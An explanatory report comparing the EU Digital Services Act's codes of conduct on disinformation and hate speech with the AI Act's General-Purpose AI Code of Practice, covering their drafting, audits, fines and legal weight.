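# DSA codes of conduct and the AI Act's general-purpose AI Code of Practice compared

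## The two laws and why each relies on codes

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 are European Union regulations, which bind companies directly in every member state. The DSA covers online intermediaries, including web hosts, social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The AI Act covers AI systems and the general-purpose models on which many of them run. Both laws place broadly worded duties on the most powerful companies in their fields and provide for voluntary codes that explain how a company might meet those duties in practice.

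A DSA code is a voluntary code of conduct under Articles 45 to 47 of the DSA. One prominent code covers disinformation and another covers illegal hate speech. The main text on the AI side is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 under Article 56 of the AI Act. Both kinds of code are forms of co-regulation, in which a law sets duties, private parties help write the detailed rules, and a public authority endorses and oversees them.

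There are decent reasons for wording the laws broadly. The same few DSA articles have to fit a video app, a clothes marketplace and a search engine, and a deadline that suits one of them may make no sense for another. AI models change faster than the EU can amend a regulation. Broad wording also leaves companies free to find the cheapest method that works, and lets authorities act on problems nobody foresaw. But a company cannot easily tell when it has done enough, and an authority that wants to fine it must first win an argument about what the words mean. Codes are supposed to reduce that uncertainty. *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2024) describes the DSA as a hybrid because the codes rest on binding duties in the statute, and those duties depend on the codes for much of their practical content.

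### The DSA: systemic risk on very large platforms

The DSA gives all intermediaries some duties, chiefly procedures for dealing with illegal content and safeguards for users whose posts a platform removes. The strictest duties apply only to very large platforms, which in this report include search engines. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU, or a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each service by name, and the strictest duties begin four months after it notifies the company. Designated services include Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube, X and Snapchat.

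Article 34 concerns finding risks. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), very large platforms must identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and again before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risk:

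- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

A platform must consider how its recommender algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices influence each of these. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, such as through fake accounts, and differences between countries and languages.

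The DSA does not define "systemic risk". As Griffin points out, Article 34 only gives examples, and they are extraordinarily broad. Under the DSA, the term effectively means broad social harm linked to very large platforms. The European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators work together on the DSA, has published its first annual report on such risks. *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by Poland's communications regulator, UKE, mentions risks as varied as child sexual abuse material, dangerous or counterfeit toys and cosmetics, and the addictive side of social media.

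Article 35 requires a very large platform to reduce the risks it has found. The measures it takes must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and tailored to those risks, and it must pay particular attention to their effects on fundamental rights. The article lists eleven kinds of measure, including redesigning an interface, testing a recommender system, verifying users' ages and labelling deepfakes. The list is introduced with "may include, where applicable", so no item on it is compulsory for every platform. One of the eleven is cooperation with other platforms through codes of conduct, so following a code is one way a platform can act on its duty to reduce risks.

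### The AI Act: every general-purpose model, then the most capable ones

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. They fall on the provider, broadly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market.

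Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models, and the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four main duties. A provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Providers of open models, with public weights and a free licence, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries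 systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models that carry systemic risk. The AI Act gives this term a legal definition, and its meaning differs from the DSA's. The annotated *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The harm must be specific to those capabilities, significant for the EU market, and able to spread at scale through products that others build on the model. Help with making a biological weapon would be an obvious candidate. So a DSA assessment starts from a service and its enormous audience, while an AI Act assessment starts from what a model can do.

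Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Both laws can apply to one product, such as a chatbot inside a very large search engine. In such cases, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, puts the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit first. The AI Office can still use its own power to investigate afterwards. Officials may use information they obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

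### What the bare text leaves open

Article 35 of the DSA mentions adapting "the speed and quality of processing notices" and, where appropriate, the expeditious removal of content. But it doesn't set a number of hours for handling reports of illegal hate speech, or a share of reports that a platform must handle in that time. A compliance officer couldn't tell from the article whether a three-day queue is acceptable.

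Signatories to the hate speech code undertake best efforts to review at least two thirds of certain notices within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes the integration of the revised Code of conduct* (2025). The Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) gives the commitment as a majority, meaning at least 50%. Two thirds appears to be the target and 50% the minimum, though the Commission's summaries do not put it that way. Either figure gives outsiders a number to check signatories against, which Article 35 alone does not.

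This fix is still limited. The figures apply to notices from "monitoring reporters", which are non-profit or public bodies with expertise in hate speech, and not to reports from ordinary users. They also measure only how quickly a platform reviews a notice, so a platform could meet the target every time and still make poor decisions about what to take down.

The AI Act has a similar gap on serious incidents. Article 55 requires a provider to report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". A company that suspects its model contributed to a power cut might reasonably want a few weeks to investigate before telling a regulator anything, and the statute does not settle whether that would be too long.

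The GPAI Code sets deadlines for signatories to report serious incidents involving their models. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, describes a limit of two days where a provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of fundamental rights. The clock starts when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement, so a long investigation does not postpone the first report.

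The code also covers follow-up reporting, and all of these rules are based on three words in the statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, lists updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and any corrective action. Signatories must keep them for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

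### Statutes, guidelines, standards and codes

Codes are one of several kinds of text that deal with these duties. A statute is binding law, here a regulation that the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments adopted. A Commission guideline is the Commission's published reading of a statute. It helps predict how the Commission will enforce the law but does not bind the courts. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the EU then references in its Official Journal. A code is a set of commitments that companies may choose to sign.

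Guidelines and codes can look similar, but they differ in who writes them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes guidelines that explain, for instance, when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider with its own duties. These guidelines interpret the statute, and the Commission issues them in its own name. With DSA codes, the Commission's role is to "encourage and facilitate" the drafting. On Griffin's reading of the DSA, private parties must write the codes, although the Commission may well help.

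The difference between codes and harmonised standards matters more, because anyone who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law until an authority shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity").

A circular saw is a simple example. EU machinery law requires, in general terms, that a machine protect its operator from moving parts. A harmonised standard might specify the guard's dimensions, its strength and the largest gap it may leave around the blade. A manufacturer that builds the guard to those specifications can sell the saw on the presumption that it meets the legal requirement. An inspector who believes the saw is dangerous anyway has to show why. A manufacturer may instead use a guard of its own design, but then has to demonstrate that it protects the operator equally well. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard for guards creates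 no presumption that the wiring is safe.

Signing an official code does not in itself create a presumption of compliance under either law, though people often assume it does. The European Commission has written this about DSA codes, and a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment expressly rules out a presumption of conformity for the AI Act's codes.

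### The institutions and the fines

The Commission is the central enforcer of both sets of duties. Under the DSA, it shares supervision with national regulators, the Digital Services Coordinators, who meet in the European Board for Digital Services. For the duties of very large platforms, however, the Commission itself investigates, inspects and fines. Under the AI Act, it alone oversees general-purpose AI models, acting through the AI Office. The Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the two are legally the same body.

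The AI Act also has a board, the European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), made up of representatives of the member states. Both boards help assess codes, but neither can impose fines.

Under the DSA, the Commission may fine a very large platform up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover for an infringement. The limit is 1% for offences such as giving misleading information or refusing an inspection. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain decisions.

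The AI Act caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The same cap applies to a provider that withholds information or denies the Commission access to a model. A company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion could be fined up to EUR 6 billion under the DSA and EUR 3 billion under the AI Act. For a company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, the cap is EUR 15 million, so a young AI company with large models and little revenue could face a fine that is heavy in proportion to its income.

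These fines punish breaches of the statutes, so a company does not owe 6% of its turnover merely for breaking a promise in a voluntary code. The codes matter because they can shape what an authority accepts as compliance, which could help or hurt enforcement. If companies wrote an easy code and the authority accepted it as good evidence without checking whether they followed it, the legal duty behind it would become much weaker. Perhaps no company would sign a demanding code that gave it no advantage. How well the DSA codes and the GPAI Code work therefore depends heavily on who writes them, what legal effect following them has, and who checks that companies do so.

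## Platform codes negotiated by their signatories, 2016 to 2022

Companies first signed the EU's codes on hate speech and disinformation in 2016 and 2018 respectively, before the DSA, when no EU law required very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. The signatories had a large part in writing both codes.

EU policymakers had long seen industry codes as a poor substitute for law, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on the AI code's place in the history of EU technology policy. They gradually accepted codes for fast-changing technologies and for subjects on which the EU was not ready to legislate.

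### The first two codes

The 2016 hate speech code is short. According to Griffin, most of its commitments concern how platforms handle third-party reports of illegal hate speech. It takes its definition from a 2008 EU decision on racism, so it covers hatred based on race, religion or ethnicity but not on sexuality, gender or disability, a limit Griffin finds hard to justify as policy. The code was formally voluntary, but the Commission was heavily involved, and European politicians were telling platforms to act "voluntarily" or face stricter laws. In November 2022 the Commission reported that progress under the code had slowed and concluded that the code needed review to fit the DSA.

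Disinformation is harder to legislate against because much of it is legal. In 2018 the Commission defined it as verifiably false or misleading information that people create and spread for profit or to deceive, and that may cause public harm. A law against it could easily restrict legitimate speech, and Griffin thinks this worry helps explain why the EU put so much effort into a voluntary code.

Industry wrote the first version of the code, according to ERGA (2020), the group that brought together Europe's national audiovisual regulators. The Commission convened a forum in May 2018, in which a Working Group of major platforms and the advertising industry drafted the code. A Sounding Board of media, academic and civil society representatives advised the Working Group and issued an opinion. The code and the opinion were both published on 26 September. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed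 in October, along with trade associations for platforms and advertisers.

The 2018 code had 15 commitments on five subjects: advertising placement, political advertising, fake accounts and bots, tools for consumers, and access for researchers. Signatories chose which of the 15 to accept. They reported on their own progress after a year and selected the outside organisation that would review those reports.

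### What official assessments found wanting

In 2019, ERGA helped the Commission monitor the code. It looked at political advertising around that year's European elections, then compared the companies' annual reports with what national regulators could observe in their own countries.

Its report called the code an important step but found that nobody could independently verify what the companies reported. Most of their figures covered the EU as a whole, so a Slovak regulator could not tell how much of the reported activity took place in Slovakia. The measures were so general that a signatory could apply them only partly or not at all. The code also did not cover TikTok, WhatsApp or Messenger, even though Facebook, which owned the last two, had signed it.

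ERGA wanted all platforms to have the same obligations, applied as uniformly as their differences allowed, with precise definitions and measurable indicators. It also recommended moving to co-regulation, with a formal backstop for monitoring and enforcement, and suggested that the EU could consider conventional regulation if some platforms still stayed out.

The Commission published its own *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) that September. The faults it found, which the European Commission's (2021) guidance summarises, overlap heavily with those ERGA found. The Commission also criticised the lack of commitments to give researchers data and how few participants came from the advertising sector.

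The COVID-19 pandemic then became what the guidance calls a "stress test" for the code. Platforms reported monthly on how they were handling false claims about the virus and, later, vaccines. They made reliable sources more visible, and the Commission thought the code had adapted well to a crisis. But the reports often did not show whether a measure applied in every country or language, and the lack of a common template made platforms difficult to compare.

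Most of these criticisms concern reporting. The platforms' data were too limited for ERGA or the Commission to measure how much the code had reduced the false content that people saw.

### The renegotiation, May 2021 to June 2022

The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020 and wanted the disinformation code to become one of the codes under the new law. On 26 May 2021, it published guidance for the signatories on what a stronger version should contain.

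In its detailed guidance, the Commission asked signatories to cut off advertising revenue for disinformation, extend fact-checking to all member states and languages, and give researchers better access to data. It distinguished service-level indicators, which measure the results of one company's policies, from structural indicators, which measure disinformation across the EU. It also asked how many staff worked on the commitments and which languages they covered. But it left the drafting to the signatories, and invited them to produce a first draft in the autumn.

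The revision of the 2018 code began in June 2021, according to the European Commission. Organisations outside the code could take part as "prospective signatories" if they were willing to accept commitments of their own. Eight joined at a meeting on 30 September, the law firm Wiggin reported in *Eight new prospective signatories join discussions on strengthening EU Commission’s Code*. They included the video platform Vimeo, the audio network Clubhouse and some advertising technology companies.

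The signatories contracted outside facilitators to run the talks. According to the European Commission, these were the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA) and Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University, who served as "honest broker". The facilitators could organise meetings and help the parties compromise, but the signatories drafted the text. For the GPAI Code, independent chairs later did the drafting.

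When outside groups discussed draft sections at a meeting on 1 February 2022, the plan was to finish the code in March, but the signatories didn't present the final version until 16 June. Griffin says the whole negotiation took just over a year. He attributes the delay to the war in Ukraine, which took up the time of the officials and platform staff negotiating the code, and to the difficulty of reaching agreement among 34 parties.

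EUbusiness' *Stronger Code of Practice on disinformation* (2022), a reprint of the Commission's questions and answers, lists all 34 signatories. Ten had taken part in the previous code and 24 were new.

| Type of signatory | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large platform companies | 5 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Twitter |
| Smaller platforms and search engines | 6 | Twitch, Vimeo, Seznam |
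| Platform trade association | 1 | DOT Europe |
| Advertising bodies and companies | 7 | World Federation of Advertisers, DoubleVerify |
| Fact-checkers | 4 | Maldita, Demagog |
| Civil society and research groups | 4 | Avaaz, Reporters Without Borders |
| Providers of expertise or technology | 7 | Adobe, NewsGuard, Who Targets Me |

Five of the code's 34 signatories were large platform companies. The other 29 could not outvote them, because each signatory chose which commitments to accept. Most of what the public might want from the code, such as changes to recommender systems or better data for researchers, also depended on those five. The trade associations signed without taking on obligations for their members, so they added fewer commitments than the size of their membership might suggest.

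The Commission strongly influenced the text but did not write it. Griffin writes that people involved generally understood that the Commission would reject a code that fell short of its expectations. Officially, the Commission describes the code as the signatories' work and does not endorse it, though it "considers that, as a whole, the Code fulfils these expectations". The Commission wrote the brief, but the signatories remained responsible for the text and for carrying it out.

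### How the 2022 code works

The 2022 code has 44 commitments and 128 measures, far more than the 15 commitments of 2018. It has four layers:

- a commitment is a general promise, such as helping users to identify disinformation;
- a measure is a more specific action that serves the commitment;
- a qualitative reporting element is a written account of what the signatory has done;
- a service-level indicator is a figure that the signatory must report.

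Each signatory fills in a subscription document listing the commitments and measures it accepts and the services they apply to, and none takes on the whole code. Meta, for example, could accept a measure for Facebook but not for WhatsApp. Some selection is unavoidable because the code covers both search engines and fact-checkers, and a fact-checking charity has no recommender system to redesign.

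The Commission's guidance had said that signatories should not, in principle, opt out of commitments relevant to their services, and that any that did should justify the decision publicly. The preamble of *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022) is softer. Signatories agree to accept the commitments that are relevant to them, and they must give reasons when they decline one because it is "not relevant or pertinent for their services". The preamble has no procedure for a company that simply does not want a relevant commitment. Such a company has an obvious reason to call the commitment irrelevant, and each signatory judges relevance for its own services.

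This was very different from the uniform obligations that ERGA had recommended. In return, the code gained closer supervision. Signatories had six months to carry out their commitments and seven months to deliver a first report. After that, very large platforms would report every six months and other signatories once a year. The signatories also agreed to run a public website, the Transparency Centre, and to sit on a permanent task-force chaired by the Commission. Its other members include ERGA, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers.

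Signatories other than very large platforms can adapt measures to their size and resources, or set out a plan to implement them fully over time. Any signatory can leave the code by notifying the task-force.

The DSA was the main reason for the largest companies to accept more than the minimum. The code's preamble states that signing up to all relevant commitments should count as a possible way to reduce systemic risks under the DSA. In June 2022, however, the DSA did not yet apply, and platforms faced no legal penalty under the code for refusing or breaking a commitment.

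### From a promise to a number: Commitment 21

Platforms that accept Commitment 21 promise to help users identify disinformation. In particular, they must make it easier for people to see fact-checks, and warning labels from other authoritative sources, in every EU language in which they offer the service.

Measure 21.1 describes tools a platform might build, including labels that show a fact-checker's rating, information panels, and notices to people who try to share a rated post or have already shared it. A platform can rely on independent fact-checkers or other authoritative sources. If it works with fact-checkers to label content, it must also develop ways to tell users that a fact-checker has rated the content they see.

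For the qualitative reporting element, a platform describes these features and lists the countries where they are available. If it works with fact-checkers, it must report the languages they work in and the labels it applies. It must also name them, unless a fact-checking organisation objects because it reasonably fears retribution or violence.

The platform must then give figures separately for each member state. At a minimum, it reports how many times its users saw fact-checks and the ratio of those views to views of the fact-checked content. For example, if users in Slovakia saw a set of false posts 400,000 times and the related fact-checks 20,000 times, the ratio would be 0.05, or one view of a fact-check for every 20 views of a false post.

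A second indicator applies only to platforms that work with fact-checkers to label content. Each of these platforms must report how many articles the fact-checkers published, how many labels it applied, and what effect this had, for instance on how often users shared content rated false.

A Slovak regulator could do much more with this than with the EU-wide totals of 2018, such as follow the ratio over time or ask why it was lower than in Czechia. But Commitment 21 sets no minimum ratio, so a platform could report 0.05 every six months and still meet its reporting requirement. A platform may also replace the standard figures with "equally pertinent metrics" if it explains why they suit its service better, which makes comparison harder. The ratio also does not cover false posts that no fact-checker examined.

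Other indicators are looser, and for two of them the negotiators postponed part of the decision about what to measure. Platforms that label political advertisements must publish "meaningful metrics" on how many they label, and the text gives some examples but allows the task-force to choose others later. For advertising revenue, the code sets up a working group to devise a reporting method within six months.

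### Excluded groups and dominant companies

The sharpest complaint about the process came in the *Joint Statement on Stakeholder Inclusion in the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, published on 24 February 2022 by four digital rights and civil liberties groups: Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, European Digital Rights and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties). It concerned the 1 February meeting, which VVA had organised and initially described as a stakeholder consultation. According to Liberties, this was the first time the negotiating parties had met outside groups to discuss draft sections.

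The four groups refused to call the meeting a consultation. Draft sections had arrived too late for most participants to study them properly. The agenda said that signatories would present the drafts, but none did, so the discussion depended on unprepared comments from the guests. Nobody had told the guests in advance which signatories would attend. More than eight months into the revision, the groups had seen only selected portions of the text. They asked for the full draft and enough time to analyse it.

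The civil society groups Avaaz, Globsec and Reporters Without Borders took part in the negotiation and signed. But a group generally had to be willing to make commitments of its own to join. This condition suits a fact-checker, which can promise to follow certain professional standards, but is awkward for a civil liberties group whose main concern is that platforms will remove too much lawful speech. Liberties complained that the consultation left no room for meaningful input on free speech, fair elections or access to information, rights that a disinformation code can easily affect.

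Commercial broadcasters had similar complaints about the process. On the day the code came out, their European trade association, ACT (2022), objected to secrecy, late documents, unanswered requests for clarification and confidentiality clauses. ACT had reason to want tougher rules for platforms, which compete with broadcasters for advertising. Still, its account of late documents matches that of the rights groups, who had quite different interests, and suggests that the extra months after March did not solve the problem.

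ACT also criticised the result, calling the commitments "a la carte" and arguing that the platforms had put off the difficult details by leaving them to the task-force. It thought the text offered few effective performance indicators, despite the Commission's guidance. The political advertising and revenue indicators support this criticism, but it is harsh on Commitment 21, which specifies some figures.

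Some of the groups that took part in the negotiation were also dissatisfied, and ten of them set out their views in Avaaz's *EU Disinformation Code* (2022). They welcomed the task-force and the commitments on algorithms and fact-checking. Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, believed that civil society's involvement had strengthened the code. But the ten groups objected that most major platforms had agreed only to test warnings for people who had already seen disinformation, without promising to introduce them. They also found several indicators too vague to show what data the platforms would publish.

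Their most telling example concerns trustworthiness indicators, which are ratings that help users judge whether a news source is reliable. The Commission had recommended them, and the final code includes them in Commitment 22. But according to NewsGuard, every large platform except Microsoft refused to commit to offering them. NewsGuard sells such ratings, so it had a financial interest, and platforms have decent reasons to be wary of ranking newspapers. Still, the episode shows that other participants could get a commitment into the text and fail to get unwilling large platforms to accept it.

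Griffin expects such imbalances whenever large companies negotiate codes. These companies have well-staffed legal and policy departments, while a small organisation may lack the money, the people or even the language skills to follow a year of EU talks. Large companies can also use the talks to agree among themselves on a low standard and offer it to the regulator together. Griffin's warning is about incentives in general and does not establish that the platforms did this in 2021 and 2022.

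### The case for letting signatories write the code

DOT Europe (2022), the platforms' trade association, described the code as a robust set of commitments that companies, researchers, civil society and fact-checkers had produced together. The more general argument for letting signatories negotiate a code is that companies know their own services and are more likely to keep promises they chose to make.

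The point about knowledge has some merit. Many messaging apps, for example, use encryption that prevents the company from reading what users send, and an outsider might draft a rule that the company could follow only by weakening that encryption. The 2022 code instead calls for such companies to make reasonable efforts to keep labels visible when users forward political advertisements, without weakening encryption. Griffin also sees an advantage in the code's modular structure, which allows detailed commitments for particular platforms and business models without applying one set of rules to everyone.

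Letting signatories choose their commitments may also have helped with recruitment. The number of signatories more than doubled between the 2018 and 2022 codes, according to the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, the later version of the text. Many small companies and charities might have stayed away from a code that required them to accept every commitment. But for the largest platforms, the approaching DSA was probably at least as strong an incentive to sign.

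But a regulator can consult companies for technical knowledge without letting them decide their own obligations. The argument about keeping promises is easier to check, and the record is poor. Twitter helped to negotiate the code, chose its own commitments and signed in June 2022, then withdrew in May 2023. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* describes how other large technology companies also backed out of commitments before the code became a DSA code in 2025.

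## The DSA gives codes legal weight, 2022 to 2024

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, four months after the signatories presented the strengthened disinformation code, and the law has applied in full since February 2024. It made voluntary codes part of the supervision of very large platforms. Officials assess the codes, auditors check whether platforms keep their commitments under them, and the Commission can consider how a platform treated a code when deciding whether that platform broke the law. But the DSA still calls the codes voluntary, and no article obliges a company to sign one.

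### Article 45: invitations, indicators and assessment

Under Article 45, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services must encourage and facilitate codes at EU level. A code can cover anything that helps to apply the DSA properly, though the article mentions illegal content and systemic risks in particular.

The Commission has a more specific power when a significant systemic risk emerges and concerns several very large platforms. It may invite those platforms to help draw up a code with specific commitments to reduce the risk and a framework for regular reporting. It may also invite smaller platforms, other intermediaries, national authorities, civil society groups and anyone else with a relevant interest.

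The final text from the Council of the EU states that the Commission "may invite" civil society, so the Commission decides which groups, if any, to invite, though Griffin, who researches platform law at Sciences Po in Paris, at one point describes this as a mandate. A digital rights group that receives no invitation, or receives the drafts the night before, has no right to better treatment under Article 45.

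The article sets stricter requirements for a code's content. The Commission and the Board "shall aim to ensure" that a code has specific objectives and key performance indicators, and that it takes account of everyone's interests, particularly those of citizens. They must also aim to have participants report regularly on their measures and results to the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator in their home country. The indicators must allow for differences in size, so a small fact-checking charity need not report as much as YouTube. The ratio of fact-check views in Commitment 21 of the disinformation code is an indicator of roughly this kind, though Article 45 does not require a target for it.

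These requirements apply to the officials, who only have to aim to meet them. The Commission and the Board must then assess whether a code meets the aims, monitor whether it achieves its objectives, and publish their conclusions. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the two bodies "may invite" them to take the necessary action. Article 45 contains no stronger sanction, and a single broken commitment would probably not trigger this one.

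Articles 46 and 47 call for codes on online advertising and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The Commission was supposed to encourage their development by February 2025 and their application by August 2025. Griffin finds the drafting of these articles uneven. Neither requires performance indicators, and the DSA's annual audit leaves out accessibility codes, so a company could advertise its adherence to an accessibility code while doing very little. She partly blames leading politicians' haste to pass the DSA. Promising a future code let them show action on a subject while putting off negotiating it.

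### The annual audit

Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its DSA duties and "any commitments undertaken" in codes under Articles 45 and 46. The platform's compliance officers must also monitor those commitments.

Signatories of the 2018 disinformation code had also chosen an outside organisation to review their reports, but Article 37 adds conditions on independence. The audit firm must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

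An audit ends with an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will implement them. It can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken. The platform publishes the audit report and its response within about three months, without confidential material.

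This is much stronger than the self-reporting that ERGA criticised in 2020. However, *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the European technology think tank Interface, reports that there was no standard method for auditing compliance with codes. Earlier codes had never been independently audited, and each had measured its results in its own way. The later section on checking adherence covers the results of the first audits.

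The audit also gives platforms a reason to accept fewer commitments, because it covers a code commitment only if the platform has accepted it. Each accepted commitment gives the auditor another specific point on which to criticise the company. If a company accepts none, the auditor still checks its ordinary DSA duties, but must work from the much vaguer wording of Article 35.

### Fines and remedies

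A negative audit opinion on a code commitment does not establish that the platform broke the law. Under Articles 73 and 74, the Commission can punish breaches of the DSA itself, of interim measures, and of binding commitments. Binding commitments are promises that a company offers during an investigation and that the Commission makes binding by a formal decision under Article 71. Promises in a voluntary code do not have that status unless a company offers them again during an investigation and the Commission makes them binding.

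King, O'Keeffe and English (2025), lawyers at A&L Goodbody, also conclude in *EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation Integrated into DSA* that a signatory's failure to comply with the disinformation code is not an infringement of the DSA. They think the lack of immediate repercussions may discourage companies from following such an extensive code in full.

EU data protection law gives codes a more explicit role in fines than the DSA does. Vander Maelen, who studied codes of conduct at Ghent University, compares the DSA with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which authorities must consider adherence to an approved code when they decide whether to fine a company and how much. The DSA's article on fines requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the infringement, but does not mention codes.

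However, the GDPR has had trouble attracting codes. Almost five years after it began to apply, authorities had approved only two transnational codes. Vander Maelen reports that strict monitoring requirements led some developers to abandon their codes partway through or near the end. The DSA avoided this problem because its two main codes already existed.

A DSA code comes closest to being compulsory under Article 75, which applies once the Commission has found that a very large platform broke one of the strictest duties. The platform must then draw up a plan to fix the problem, which has to include an independent audit and may include a commitment to join a relevant code. The Board has one month to give its opinion on the plan. The Commission then has another month to decide whether it is good enough, and must take any commitment to join a code into account.

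Suppose the Commission finds that a video platform did too little about fake accounts before an election. The platform offers to accept the disinformation code's commitments on fake accounts, and the Commission approves the plan. If the platform later abandons those commitments, it is failing to carry out a legal remedy, and the Commission could impose periodic penalties. Article 75 makes joining a code an attractive offer for a platform to make, but it does not expressly empower the Commission to order a platform to join one.

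### The mitigation benchmark

Most platforms will encounter codes through their ordinary duty to reduce systemic risks, long before any finding of infringement. Article 35(1)(h) of the DSA includes codes among the possible measures for reducing these risks, but does not specify how much weight the Commission should give to a platform's adherence.

Under Recital 104, a very large platform's compliance with a code on subjects such as disinformation, manipulation or harm to minors "may be considered as an appropriate risk mitigating measure". But participating in a code and implementing it "should not in itself presume compliance" with the DSA. If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part "without proper explanations", the Commission could take that into account, where relevant, when it decides whether the platform has infringed the DSA.

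Recitals help authorities and courts interpret a law, but they do not create duties themselves. The wording here is also cautious, since compliance "may" count in a platform's favour and refusal "could" count against it.

These provisions make a code a mitigation benchmark, a yardstick the Commission can use to judge whether a very large platform has reduced its systemic risks adequately. EUbusiness used the word "benchmark" when it reported on the disinformation code's conversion into a DSA code in 2025. The consequences depend on what the platform does:

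| What a very large platform does | What can follow under the DSA |
|---|---|
| Signs a code and keeps its commitments | The Commission may accept this as appropriate mitigation, but can still find an infringement |
| Signs and breaks its commitments | Auditors can report the failure, and the platform loses evidence in its favour, but the broken promise is not itself an infringement |
| Refuses an invitation and explains why | Recital 104 does not count the refusal against it, but it must still reduce its risks by other means |
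| Refuses an invitation without a proper explanation | The Commission could consider the refusal when deciding whether the platform infringed the DSA |

Following the disinformation code does not give a platform a legal presumption of compliance with the DSA, unlike the presumption a manufacturer gets from following a harmonised standard. A platform might sign the code, label every post that its fact-checkers rate as false, and receive a positive audit. The Commission might then discover that the platform's recommender system had shown a false claim about polling dates to millions of people before any fact-checker saw it. The platform could cite its work under the code as evidence that it took the risk seriously, but the Commission could still conclude that the measures were ineffective.

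When the Commission made the hate speech code a DSA code in January 2025, it reserved the right to assess each platform case by case, Stieffatre reports in *European Commission officially integrates code of conduct on countering hate speech*.

Interface believes that platforms outside a code must prove that they take equivalent measures. This goes somewhat further than the DSA's wording. Article 35 requires every very large platform to mitigate risks adequately, whether or not it has signed a code, and a platform could comply through measures quite unlike those in the code. The practical difference may be small, though, because officials will probably ask a company that rejected a detailed code what it does instead. The AI Act, by contrast, has an explicit rule for providers that do not rely on its code.

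### Are the codes really voluntary?

Under Recital 103, codes have a "voluntary nature" and companies are free to decide whether to participate. The recital also describes very large platforms' cooperation in drafting codes and adherence to them as important in certain circumstances. Griffin calls this "paradoxical and arguably disingenuous". In her view, very large platforms cannot realistically comply with the DSA without participating in codes, so the codes are binding in effect.

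Griffin's argument starts from the vagueness of Articles 34 and 35, which gives the Commission wide discretion to decide what satisfies them. Joining a code is perhaps the simplest way for a platform to show that it is reducing its risks. A platform that stays out loses this evidence and may have its refusal held against it. If it joins, it is audited, and a negative report could point the Commission towards an infringement of the DSA. The Commission also invites the participants and judges whether their commitments are adequate, so Griffin thinks its invitations will be difficult to refuse.

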